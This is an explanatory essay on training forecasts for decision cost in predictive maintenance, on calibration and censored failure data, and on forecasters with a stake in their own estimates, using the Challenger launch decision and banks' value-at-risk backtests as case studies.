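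Xie and colleagues get round this by adding random noise to the parameters. The average loss over many noisy copies of a model changes smoothly, even though the loss of each copy is a staircase. In a common version of the method, the computer draws a random direction u, moves the parameters θ a distance σ along it and then against it, and estimates the gradient as

g = u × [L(θ + σu) − L(θ − σu)] / (2σ),

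averaged over many draws, where L is the decision loss. Take a single parameter, and suppose the regret is 1 when the parameter is below 2 and 0 otherwise. At 1.5 the slope is zero. Moving the parameter by 1 each way gives a regret of 0 at 2.5 and 1 at 0.5, so g is −0.5, and the computer raises the parameter. If it had moved the parameter by only 0.1, it would have found a regret of 1 on both sides and learned nothing. Very large moves blur many steps together, so the choice of σ matters.

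Wang and colleagues get around the problem by using a weighted blend of slots instead of a single slot, since the blend changes smoothly with the forecast. A breakdown costs the same whether the planned replacement was one cycle late or fifty, so they also swap the true regret for a substitute that keeps rising the later the replacement is planned. *PolyStepOR* (2026) needs no gradients because it tries changes to the model and compares the resulting costs. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) first reduces both prediction error and decision loss, then shifts towards decision loss as training goes on, because the cost signal is weak and noisy while the forecasts are still poor.

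### Turbofan experiments

Wang and colleagues tested cost training on simulated C-MAPSS engines, with 80 for training and 20 for testing. If an engine has already served k cycles, has y cycles left and is due for replacement in z cycles, the cost of the plan is

c_p / (z + k) if z is at most y, and c_c / (y + k) if z is greater than y.

The regret is this cost minus c_p / (y + k), the cost of replacing the engine just in time. The researchers set c_p at 100 and c_c at 500. For an engine that has served 150 cycles and has 50 left, replacement ten cycles early costs 100/190, or 0.526 per cycle, compared with 0.5 for perfect timing. If replacement is planned ten cycles too late, the engine fails first and the cost is 500/200, or 2.5 per cycle. The late plan has about 76 times the regret of the early one.

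Averaging this cost over engines, a shortcut Kamariotis and colleagues had warned against, understates the cost of failures late in a long engine life.

The researchers compared the two ways of training at 2,020 moments in the last 100 cycles of the 20 test engines' lives. Training on cost lowered the average cost by 9.3%. The average gap between the planned replacement and the actual failure fell from 20.9 cycles to 11.3, but the number of plans that ended in a breakdown rose from 5 to 12. At these prices, using engines for longer saved more than the extra breakdowns cost.

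Xie and colleagues, all of whom worked on that study, compared two policies on turbofan data. Under stochastic optimization, the operator uses the forecast distribution to compute the expected cost of every available maintenance slot and chooses the cheapest. Under a quantile policy, the operator replaces the engine before the forecast probability of failure passes a fixed tolerance, here 1%. The researchers judged both policies by their regret.

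They report that cost training reduced average regret by up to 22% in their long-term evaluation. In another comparison, which used the quantile policy, their results imply a reduction of nearly 28%. The models ranked differently by regret than by accuracy, as measured by logarithmic score and mean absolute error.

The gain was largest when the policy was misaligned with what the decision-maker wanted, as the quantile policy was. Under stochastic optimization, c_p and c_c already affect the choice of slot, so cost training only has to make up for errors in the forecast. The quantile policy does not use these costs, so given the same forecast, it would replace the engine on the same day whether a breakdown cost five or fifty times as much as a planned replacement. The costs can affect that day only if training builds them into the forecast, so cost training makes up for a crude policy as well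 as a crude model.

Cost training lowers cost by changing what the tolerance means. With accurate forecasts, a tolerance of 1% should lead to failures in about 1% of cases. The accuracy-trained models led to almost no failures, which suggests that they overstated the risk of early failure and wasted engine life. After cost training, the failure rate rose to between 1.7% and 2.5%. That is fine if the 1% was a rough guess at the cheapest level of risk. If it was a safety limit, the failure rate exceeded it, and it would be better to keep the accurate forecasts and include the prices in the maintenance policy.

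### Batteries for electric aircraft

In *End-to-end predict-and-optimize dynamic predictive maintenance planning integrating prognostics*, Van Oosterom and Mitici (2026) use a network that estimates the cost of each possible replacement day directly from sensor data, without forecasting remaining life. A planning program then assigns batteries to days to minimize the total estimated cost.

The study used laboratory data on 22 lithium-ion batteries that had gone through repeated simulated flights of a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Each mission included charging, take-off, cruise and landing, and the conditions varied from battery to battery. After every 50 missions, a full discharge measured the remaining capacity. A battery counted as failed once its capacity fell to 85% of the original.

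From these records, van Oosterom and Mitici simulated a fleet of 25 aircraft that each flew ten trips a day for ten years. A planned replacement cost 100 and a breakdown 1,000. The hangar could take one aircraft a day for planned work, and the program revised its ten-day plan every morning. The researchers trained and tested their models on different batteries, using six splits, and averaged the results over 100 simulations. They compared their method with estimate-then-optimize planning based on either a single forecast of remaining life or a full distribution. One of the distribution models was a mixture density network, which forecasts by adding several bell curves.

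| Planning method | Planned replacements | Breakdowns | Battery life used | Total cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 1,659.9 | 4.5 | 97.9% | 170,490 | 0% |
| Single forecast, LSTM | 1,125.2 | 594.6 | 94.8% | 707,120 | 315% |
| Distribution, LSTM | 1,692.9 | 107.7 | 88.9% | 276,990 | 62% |
| Distribution, mixture density network | 1,740.1 | 79.2 | 90.2% | 253,210 | 49% |
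| Direct cost estimates, LSTM | 1,699.7 | 60.2 | 91.2% | 230,170 | 35% |

The single forecasts gave the target dates closest to the true end of life but led to by far the highest costs. The dates were often slightly too late, and without a safety margin each such error meant a breakdown. Compared with the best distribution forecasts, direct cost estimates reduced breakdowns by 24% and total cost by 9.1% (the abstract gives 9.4%). Breakdowns and wasted life fell together, which they did not in the turbofan study by Wang and colleagues. The main change came in a battery's last five days, when the cost-trained network nearly always led to immediate replacement, while the distribution forecasts often led to waiting another day.

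The comparison has three limitations. First, Van Oosterom and Mitici chose the size of the mixture density network by its forecast accuracy and the size of the cost-trained network by its regret. In the latter search, regret ranged from 36% to 220% depending on the network's size, so choosing both networks by regret might have narrowed the gap between 49% and 35%. Second, every method planned with a cost function whose lateness penalty grew each day, although a breakdown in the simulation always cost 1,000. Third, the 100 simulations all used the same 22 batteries, so they average out random variation in the schedule but can't show how the method would do on other batteries.

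With so few batteries, a model may also overfit, meaning it does well on the training data but not on new data. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) found that overfitting can happen even when researchers tune only the parameters of a maintenance policy to lower the final cost, and a neural network has far more parameters.

Other researchers have also dropped the forecast of remaining life. *Decision at First Sight* describes a network that produces maintenance schedules directly from sensor data. On fleets of commercial lithium-ion batteries, its costs were 22% to 35% lower than those of estimate-then-optimize, but users can't infer a failure probability from the network's schedules.

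### Cost-tuned forecasts as probabilities

The main objection to cost training is that it can make a forecast useless to anyone with different costs. A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) sets out a theorem that if a forecast is calibrated, every user does best by acting as if it were correct, whatever her costs, and that only a calibrated forecast can safely be taken at face value by every possible user. Cost training instead fits a forecast to one user's costs. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) explains that a cost function requires good calibration only where the best action is in doubt, and that this region differs between decision-makers.

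When Wang and colleagues trained turbofan forecasts for accuracy, about half the engines failed before the median of their forecast distribution, as expected of a well-calibrated forecast. After cost training, about half failed before the 5% quantile, the point by which the forecast gave them only a 5% chance of failing. The planned replacements were cheap because the policy worked well with the distorted distribution. But an engineer who used the same distribution to decide whether an aircraft could safely make a long trip would badly underestimate the risk.

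The savings also depend on how much a breakdown costs relative to a preventive replacement. The cost-trained model saved about ten cycles per plan out of a life of roughly 200, or 5% of a replacement, which adds up to about 100 preventive replacements over 2,020 plans. The seven extra breakdowns cost as much as 28 preventive replacements at the study's prices, but would cost as much as 343 if a breakdown were 50 times as expensive as a preventive replacement.

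One reply is that a forecast with a single user doesn't need to mean anything to anyone else. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which correcting a miscalibrated forecast doesn't help one decision-maker, because she would take the same actions anyway. Another reply is that an engineer can recalibrate the forecast afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this with the 5% quantile and got a usable forecast of remaining life. Its average error was 7.78 cycles, compared with 7.30 for the accuracy-trained model.

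We can test these replies with a small example. Three groups of 100 pumps have monthly failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. A breakdown costs 10,000 dollars at every plant, but an overhaul costs 1,000 at plant A, 400 at plant B and 4,000 at plant C. The plants therefore overhaul a pump when its forecast failure probability exceeds 0.10, 0.04 and 0.40, respectively. Suppose a model trained to minimize plant A's costs forecasts 0.03, 0.03 and 0.60 for the three groups. Each forecast is on the same side of 0.10 as the true probability, so plant A still makes the right overhaul decisions.

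| Forecasts for the three groups | Plant A's loss (thousand dollars) | Plant B's loss (thousand dollars) | Plant C's loss (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities: 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Tuned for plant A: 0.03, 0.03, 0.60 | 200 | 140 | 500 |
| Tuned for plant A, then recalibrated: 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 | 200 | 120 | 400 |

Plants B and C lose 40,000 and 100,000 dollars by using plant A's forecasts uncorrected. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the share of pumps that fail when the model gives that forecast. This solves all of plant C's problem but only half of plant B's. The cost-trained model gives the first two groups the same forecast because plant A treats them alike, and no later correction can separate them. Plant B can trust the corrected forecast of 0.05, so it overhauls all 300 pumps, including 100 that don't need it.

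*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) describes a weaker standard, decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average only within the sets of cases that matter for choosing an action. For plant A, that means an average of 0.05 for the pumps it leaves alone and 0.30 for those it overhauls. The recalibrated forecasts already meet this standard, so requiring it wouldn't help plant B either.

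Preserving the distinctions during training would be safer. A modeller could train on regret averaged over all thresholds, with most of the weight near plant A's threshold and a little everywhere else. This loss would be strictly proper by the Schervish result described earlier, so a flexible enough model would do best by reporting 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. With a less flexible model, plant A would lose some of its savings, but others could use the forecasts. That seems worthwhile unless the operator is sure that its prices won't change and nobody else will use the forecast.

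Recalibration also has a practical problem. Correcting 0.60 to 0.30 requires observing how often those pumps fail without an overhaul, but Plant A overhauls all 100.

### Parts replaced before they fail

Plant A's missing failures are an example of censoring. If T is when a part would fail and C is when a crew replaces it, the records contain only the earlier of the two and whether it was a failure or a replacement. A part replaced at cycle 240 might otherwise have failed at cycle 241 or at cycle 400.

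Censoring does little harm if replacement has nothing to do with the part's condition. Suppose that of 100 parts, crews replace 60 soon after installation, 10 fail before cycle 300, and 30 run past it. If the crews picked the 60 at random, the other 40 are a fair sample, and the estimated chance of failure by cycle 300 is 10/40, or 25%. But Lindqvist (2007), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, points out that crews replace parts because they look worn, so replacement times and failure times are related. If left in place, anywhere from none to all of the 60 parts might have failed before cycle 300, so the true chance could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range. In general, when the two times are related in an unknown way, the data can't determine the distribution of failure times, and the worst-case bounds are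 wide. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) traces this result to work by Tsiatis in 1975 and Peterson in 1976.

Better predictive maintenance makes this worse, because the more closely replacement follows the warning signs, the less we can learn from the surviving records about parts with those signs.

Run-to-failure experiments avoid the problem because nobody intervenes. The battery tests continued past the 85% limit, so van Oosterom and Mitici knew when each battery would have reached it. If their simulation replaced a battery eight days early, they could count exactly eight days of wasted life against the planner. Batteries suit this method particularly well because "failure" here means crossing a capacity limit, so a laboratory can run them to failure cheaply and without destroying anything. The results don't cover sudden faults or conditions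 that weren't tested.

*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes records of one unnamed engine component in a fleet of Scania trucks. Of the 23,550 trucks in the training set, 21,278 had no repair of that component during the study, so their failure times are unknown. The data set counts the component as failed in the other 2,272 because a workshop repaired or replaced it. A model trained on these labels predicts when workshops will intervene, which may be well before the component would have failed.

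The Component X data set includes a table of costs for scoring predictions. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reports lower costs than earlier methods, using a method that assumes wear never decreases. Those costs still depend on the workshops' judgement about when to replace a component. If a workshop replaced one too early, the scoring would count a missed failure against a model that recommended waiting, even though no failure happened.

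Training on such labels could also make each new model replace engines earlier than the last. Suppose an operator replaces an engine at cycle 240 that would have failed at cycle 247, and records the replacement as a failure. A model trained to replace engines one ten-cycle step before failure would learn to replace similar engines at cycle 230. If the operator also recorded those replacements as failures, the next model would learn to replace engines at cycle 220. Treating replaced parts as healthy creates the opposite error, because the parts closest to failure would count as evidence of long life.

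Operators can still learn something about failure without run-to-failure data. In *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) prove that, under one added condition, an analyst can recover the ratio between the effects of two factors even when the link between failure and censoring is unknown. An operator might learn, for example, that heat shortens a part's life twice as much as vibration does. But the operator can't tell from this ratio whether the chance of failure this month is above or below C/L. To find that out, the operator needs to either assume something about how crews choose which parts to replace or leave some randomly chosen parts in service.

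## The Space Shuttle: rare failures forecast by the organisation that launched

Engineers can run batteries and simulated engines until they fail, but NASA could not do that with the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried its crews to orbit from 1981 to 2011. In 135 flights, NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with everyone on board. NASA had promised frequent, cheap launches to win support for the program, and it both estimated the risk of its flights and set the rules for launching them.

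### Estimates a thousandfold apart

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, on the program's 25th flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, compared estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could expect to lose only one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

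The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' estimates. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

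The low figures had a weaker basis. NASA needed risk estimates because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study found boosters of this kind failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set that rate aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgment. An internal analysis at its Johnson Space Center then put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

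Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the Shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. A NASA official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996) remembered the agency's estimate for the whole vehicle as 1 in 10,000.

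### The decision to launch Challenger

On the eve of the launch, the argument was about rubber seals and cold weather rather than any of these numbers. Each booster was made of steel segments, and a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring sealed each joint against hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

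The commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs that evening's teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, was asked to quantify his concern and said he had no data to do so. A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Lund later testified that they had tried to find a way to prove the motor wouldn't work, but couldn't.

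In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to show that it was not. This was a different policy. If NASA delays a launch unless someone can show it is safe, a small probability of failure is enough to stop it. If NASA launches unless someone can prove that a seal will fail, the threshold for stopping is close to 1, so estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 both lead to a launch. The engineers' general estimate was therefore unlikely to affect the decision, even if someone had brought it up. Nobody had invited a safety or reliability engineer to the teleconference, according to another chapter of the commission's report, *The Silent Safety Program*.

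The managers' estimate mattered more before the launch decision than during it. Feynman thought its worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly, as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of those citizens, the teacher Christa McAuliffe, died on Challenger. Feynman suggested that managers either gave the figure to protect their funding or sincerely believed it and had lost touch with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and honestly judged the risk acceptable. One accident isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but banks forecast their own losses so often that researchers can measure the bias.

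### Scoring the two forecasts

Suppose a precaution that would make a flight safe costs 1 unit and the loss of a vehicle costs 1,000. The threshold C/L is then 1 in 1,000, so an operator who believes the engineers takes the precaution on every flight, and one who believes the managers never takes it. The table shows the total scores over all flights, where lower is better.

| | Managers: 1 in 100,000 | Engineers: 1 in 100 |
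|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 flights without a loss | 99.98% | 79% |
| Logarithmic score after 24 flights | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Decision loss after 24 flights | 0 | 24 |
| Logarithmic score after Challenger | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| Brier score after Challenger | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Decision loss after Challenger | 1,000 | 25 |

For the first 24 flights, the managers' forecast scored better than the engineers' by every measure, and a forecast of zero risk would have scored better still. But those flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate, because 24 flights without a loss were 99.98% likely on their estimate and 79% likely on the engineers', a ratio of 1.27 to 1. After the loss on the 25th flight, the record was 786 times as likely on the engineers' estimate. The Brier score still barely distinguishes the two estimates, because it gives little weight to low thresholds. Over the program's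 135 flights, the probability of two or more losses is about 39% on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and about one in a million on the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

If the precaution cost a twentieth as much as a vehicle, both forecasts would lead to a launch every time, so their decision losses would be equal even after the accident. NASA's policy was to launch, so its realized loss did not depend on which forecast one believed. It flew 24 times without losing a vehicle, then lost one with seven people on board. Scoring the engineers' forecast by decision loss requires imagining a policy that acted on it. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, nobody would have found out whether the seals would have failed in the cold.

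*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk of earlier shuttle flights using NASA's latest risk model and what the agency had learned in 30 years of flying. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results, which were 1 in 12 for the first flight and later 1 in 10. A news report that Pearlman (2011) reposted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the program. By these figures, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. At 1 in 10, NASA had an 8% chance of getting through 24 flights without a loss.

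These estimates come from a model built with knowledge of both accidents, so they are not observed failure rates. They imply about 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights. The single loss that occurred is consistent with them, because they give a 27% chance of one loss or none. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have understated the risk about fivefold, which implies a forecast of roughly 1 in 50. Even a careful forecaster with no stake in the answer would have been badly wrong, because analysts did not yet understand the main dangers.

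### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

If every flight has the same probability p of a loss, independently of the others, the probability of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were 3/n or more, a clean record would turn up at most about 5% of the time.)

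For 24 flights the bound is 3/24, or about 1 in 8, so the record before Challenger couldn't rule out even a risk of 1 in 10. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 100 would have taken about 300 flights without a failure, more than twice as many as the Shuttle ever made. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000, or one a day for 820 years.

The bound also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so NASA had no earlier flights in similar conditions from which to calculate a bound.

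In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied similar reasoning to aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

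Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as programmers correct errors, but they showed that this still needs far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that check one another. If two versions each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, they would fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and testing whether versions fail independently at such low rates would take as long as testing the combined system directly.

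Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no strong prior opinion should put the probability that it will run for another s hours at roughly t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. On this reasoning, 24 Shuttle flights without a loss left about an even chance of a loss in the next 24. The observer can be much more confident than this only if she was already confident before she saw the system run. Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for confidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, and judged them too weak to support the most extreme reliability claims.

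A manager who already believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 could still believe it after 24 clean flights without contradiction. But that belief came almost entirely from what the manager thought before the flights.

Engineers can instead calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test. After Challenger, the National Research Council urged NASA to do more of this, as GAO's *Space Shuttle* notes. Such calculations leave out whatever the analyst hasn't thought of. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first full study of this kind for nuclear power predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, whereas three occurred in about 15,000. Two of the three involved causes the study had not covered. This record is only moderately strong evidence that the predicted rate was too low, since there would be about a 4% chance of three or more core melts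 at that rate.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for unknown risks based on the history of comparable systems. The total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers and three times for the American Atlas, but about equal to it for Delta, which used proven parts. This correction is sensible where comparable systems exist, but the right multiplier is very uncertain for something new.

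### Near misses and precursors

Feynman accepted that flights could never confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. But he pointed out that if the risk was much higher, engineers should see troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. Engineers score forecasts against near misses, which stop just short of disaster, and precursors, which are earlier steps towards one, because both are more common than disasters. Researchers now do the same with near failures in AI models.

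Many precursors appeared in the O-rings, which sealed the booster joints. Their designers had expected that hot gas would never reach them, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after all but one of the flights before the accident, so engineers could inspect the seals. They found the first erosion after the second flight, in 1981. By January 1986, they had found heat damage in the joints between booster segments on 7 of the 23 flights they could inspect. A forecast of no damage had clearly failed years before anyone could score a forecast that no shuttle would be lost.

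Precursors help only partway, as a simple breakdown shows:

P(loss) = P(damage) × P(loss if there is damage).

The first factor, the chance of seal damage on a flight, was about 7/23, or 30%. For the overall risk to be 1 in 100,000, seal damage could cause a loss no more than about once in 30,000 times. Seven flights with seal damage and no loss show only that this second factor was probably below 35%. A more precise estimate had to come from laboratory tests and an understanding of how the seals worked.

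NASA and Thiokol had such an estimate. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a primary O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring held, but it eroded too. In this near miss, the primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the calculated maximum.

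The manager of the booster project responded with a launch constraint, meant to prevent flights until engineers had resolved the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and the senior officials responsible for that launch didn't know it existed. He blamed the erosion on a leak test that had failed to detect a bad seal, and NASA raised the test pressure. But high-pressure tests blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

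Every damaged flight also came home safely, so each could be taken as evidence that the damage was harmless. On one flight, the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. A safety factor allows for unforeseen loads on a design that otherwise works as intended, and these seals were not supposed to erode at all. The model used to predict erosion was also imprecise, since some of the measurements it was based on were about twice what its formula gave.

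The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as they saw more of it. Reviews before each flight concentrated on problems outside previous experience. Each new kind of damage became part of that experience, so fewer later problems counted as new.

NASA did something similar with cracks in the turbine blades of the main engines. American aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure and certified a part for only half the time that test samples had run without one. Engineers found cracks in Shuttle blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. It also argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Redefining failure after seeing the results can make almost any forecast look good. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow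 slowly enough to be safe, but NASA had little evidence for this.

Engineers can also miss the warning in precursors by looking only at the flights that had them. The night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above (the 20 include one flight whose boosters sank). All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in the joints between segments, so the higher pressure might have caused the damage instead. But six of the 15 flights tested at that pressure had damage, and the four coldest would all be among those six by chance only about once in 90 times.

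NASA also used precursors well when it tested the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a customer looking for faults would. The group treated any error as serious, even though no flight had been at risk, and studied its cause to prevent similar mistakes. Unexpected errors had turned up at this stage only about six times. The testers did not have to justify a launch, and they had decided what would count as a failure before they saw the results. Feynman considered this system of the highest quality, but noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

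## Bank risk models: forecasts that set the forecaster's own capital requirement

Large banks forecast their trading losses every working day, so in five weeks they collect as many outcomes as NASA did in the 24 flights before Challenger. Like NASA, they have a stake in their own forecasts. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Banks with riskier trading positions must hold more capital, and since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks measure that risk themselves.

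The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of 50 million dollars forecasts that it will lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Under the internal models approach, this forecast determines the bank's capital requirement for trading. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, give the original formula as

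capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × the average VaR of the past 60 days,

where k is a multiplier of at least 3 and VaR covers ten days. Banks typically get the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. A steady one-day VaR of 50 million dollars therefore requires 474 million dollars of capital. If the bank reported 40 million instead, it would need only 379 million and could use the other 95 million elsewhere.

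### The Basel backtest

Supervisors check these forecasts with a backtest, a comparison of past forecasts with actual results. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank supervisors, set out the original procedure in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, the bank compares its trading result with the one-day VaR it had forecast. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the last 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate 99% forecast should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

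The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones. In the green zone, with up to four exceptions, the multiplier stays at 3. In the yellow zone, it rises to 3.40 for five exceptions, 3.50 for six, 3.65 for seven, 3.75 for eight and 3.85 for nine. At ten or more exceptions, the bank is in the red zone and the multiplier is 4.

A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase only by showing that its model is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it was on the engineers who wanted to stop. In the red zone, the increase is automatic unless the circumstances are extraordinary, such as when a market upheaval causes many exceptions at once.

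If exceptions are independent and each day has the same probability p of one, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The table applies this to an accurate model and three inaccurate ones. The second column shows how far VaR would be understated if trading results followed a normal distribution.

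| Share of days the VaR really covers | VaR too low by | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, and a model that covers only 98% of days has four or fewer about 44% of the time. If a supervisor initially thought the two equally likely, a green result (four or fewer exceptions) would raise her confidence that the model was accurate only from 50% to 67%. The committee decided against a single pass mark because any cutoff would either fail too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. With four years of data and a yellow zone starting at 15 exceptions, the 98% model would stay below the yellow zone only about 10% of the time, but a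 bank may have changed both its model and its business by then.

The penalties are also mild. Suppose the bank in the example reports 40 million dollars when its true VaR is 50 million. With normally distributed results, it can expect about eight exceptions a year, which raise the multiplier to 3.75. Its requirement is then 474 million dollars, the same as if it had reported honestly. This is roughly what the committee intended, since it chose the increases to bring an inaccurate model back to the 99% standard. But the bank keeps whatever it gained before the exceptions accumulated, and in a calm year they may never occur. Because the multiplier stops at 4, a bank that halved its VaR would need only 316 million dollars of capital even in the red zone. Closer scrutiny and the risk that the supervisor will forbid it to use its own model deter it from going that far.

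### Evidence that banks understate risk

Understating VaR lowers a bank's capital requirement now, but may raise it later if there are too many exceptions, days when losses exceed VaR. The immediate reduction is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital. Begley and colleagues tested whether such banks understate VaR more, using 497 quarterly observations of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. More exceptions after a fall in capital would therefore suggest understatement rather than risk-taking.

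The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected 0.63. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks at once. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, this effect corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low, as in the example above. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the effect was 4.35 exceptions.

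Begley and colleagues also looked at banks close to the yellow zone. Those with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters could expect to end up in it anyway, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The difference is large, but the first group has only 24 observations, and a bank with a poor model would also tend to have many exceptions in successive quarters.

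A bank can lower its VaR without falsifying anything, because it chooses how to build the model. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method and the amount of historical data, and that banks with low equity capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

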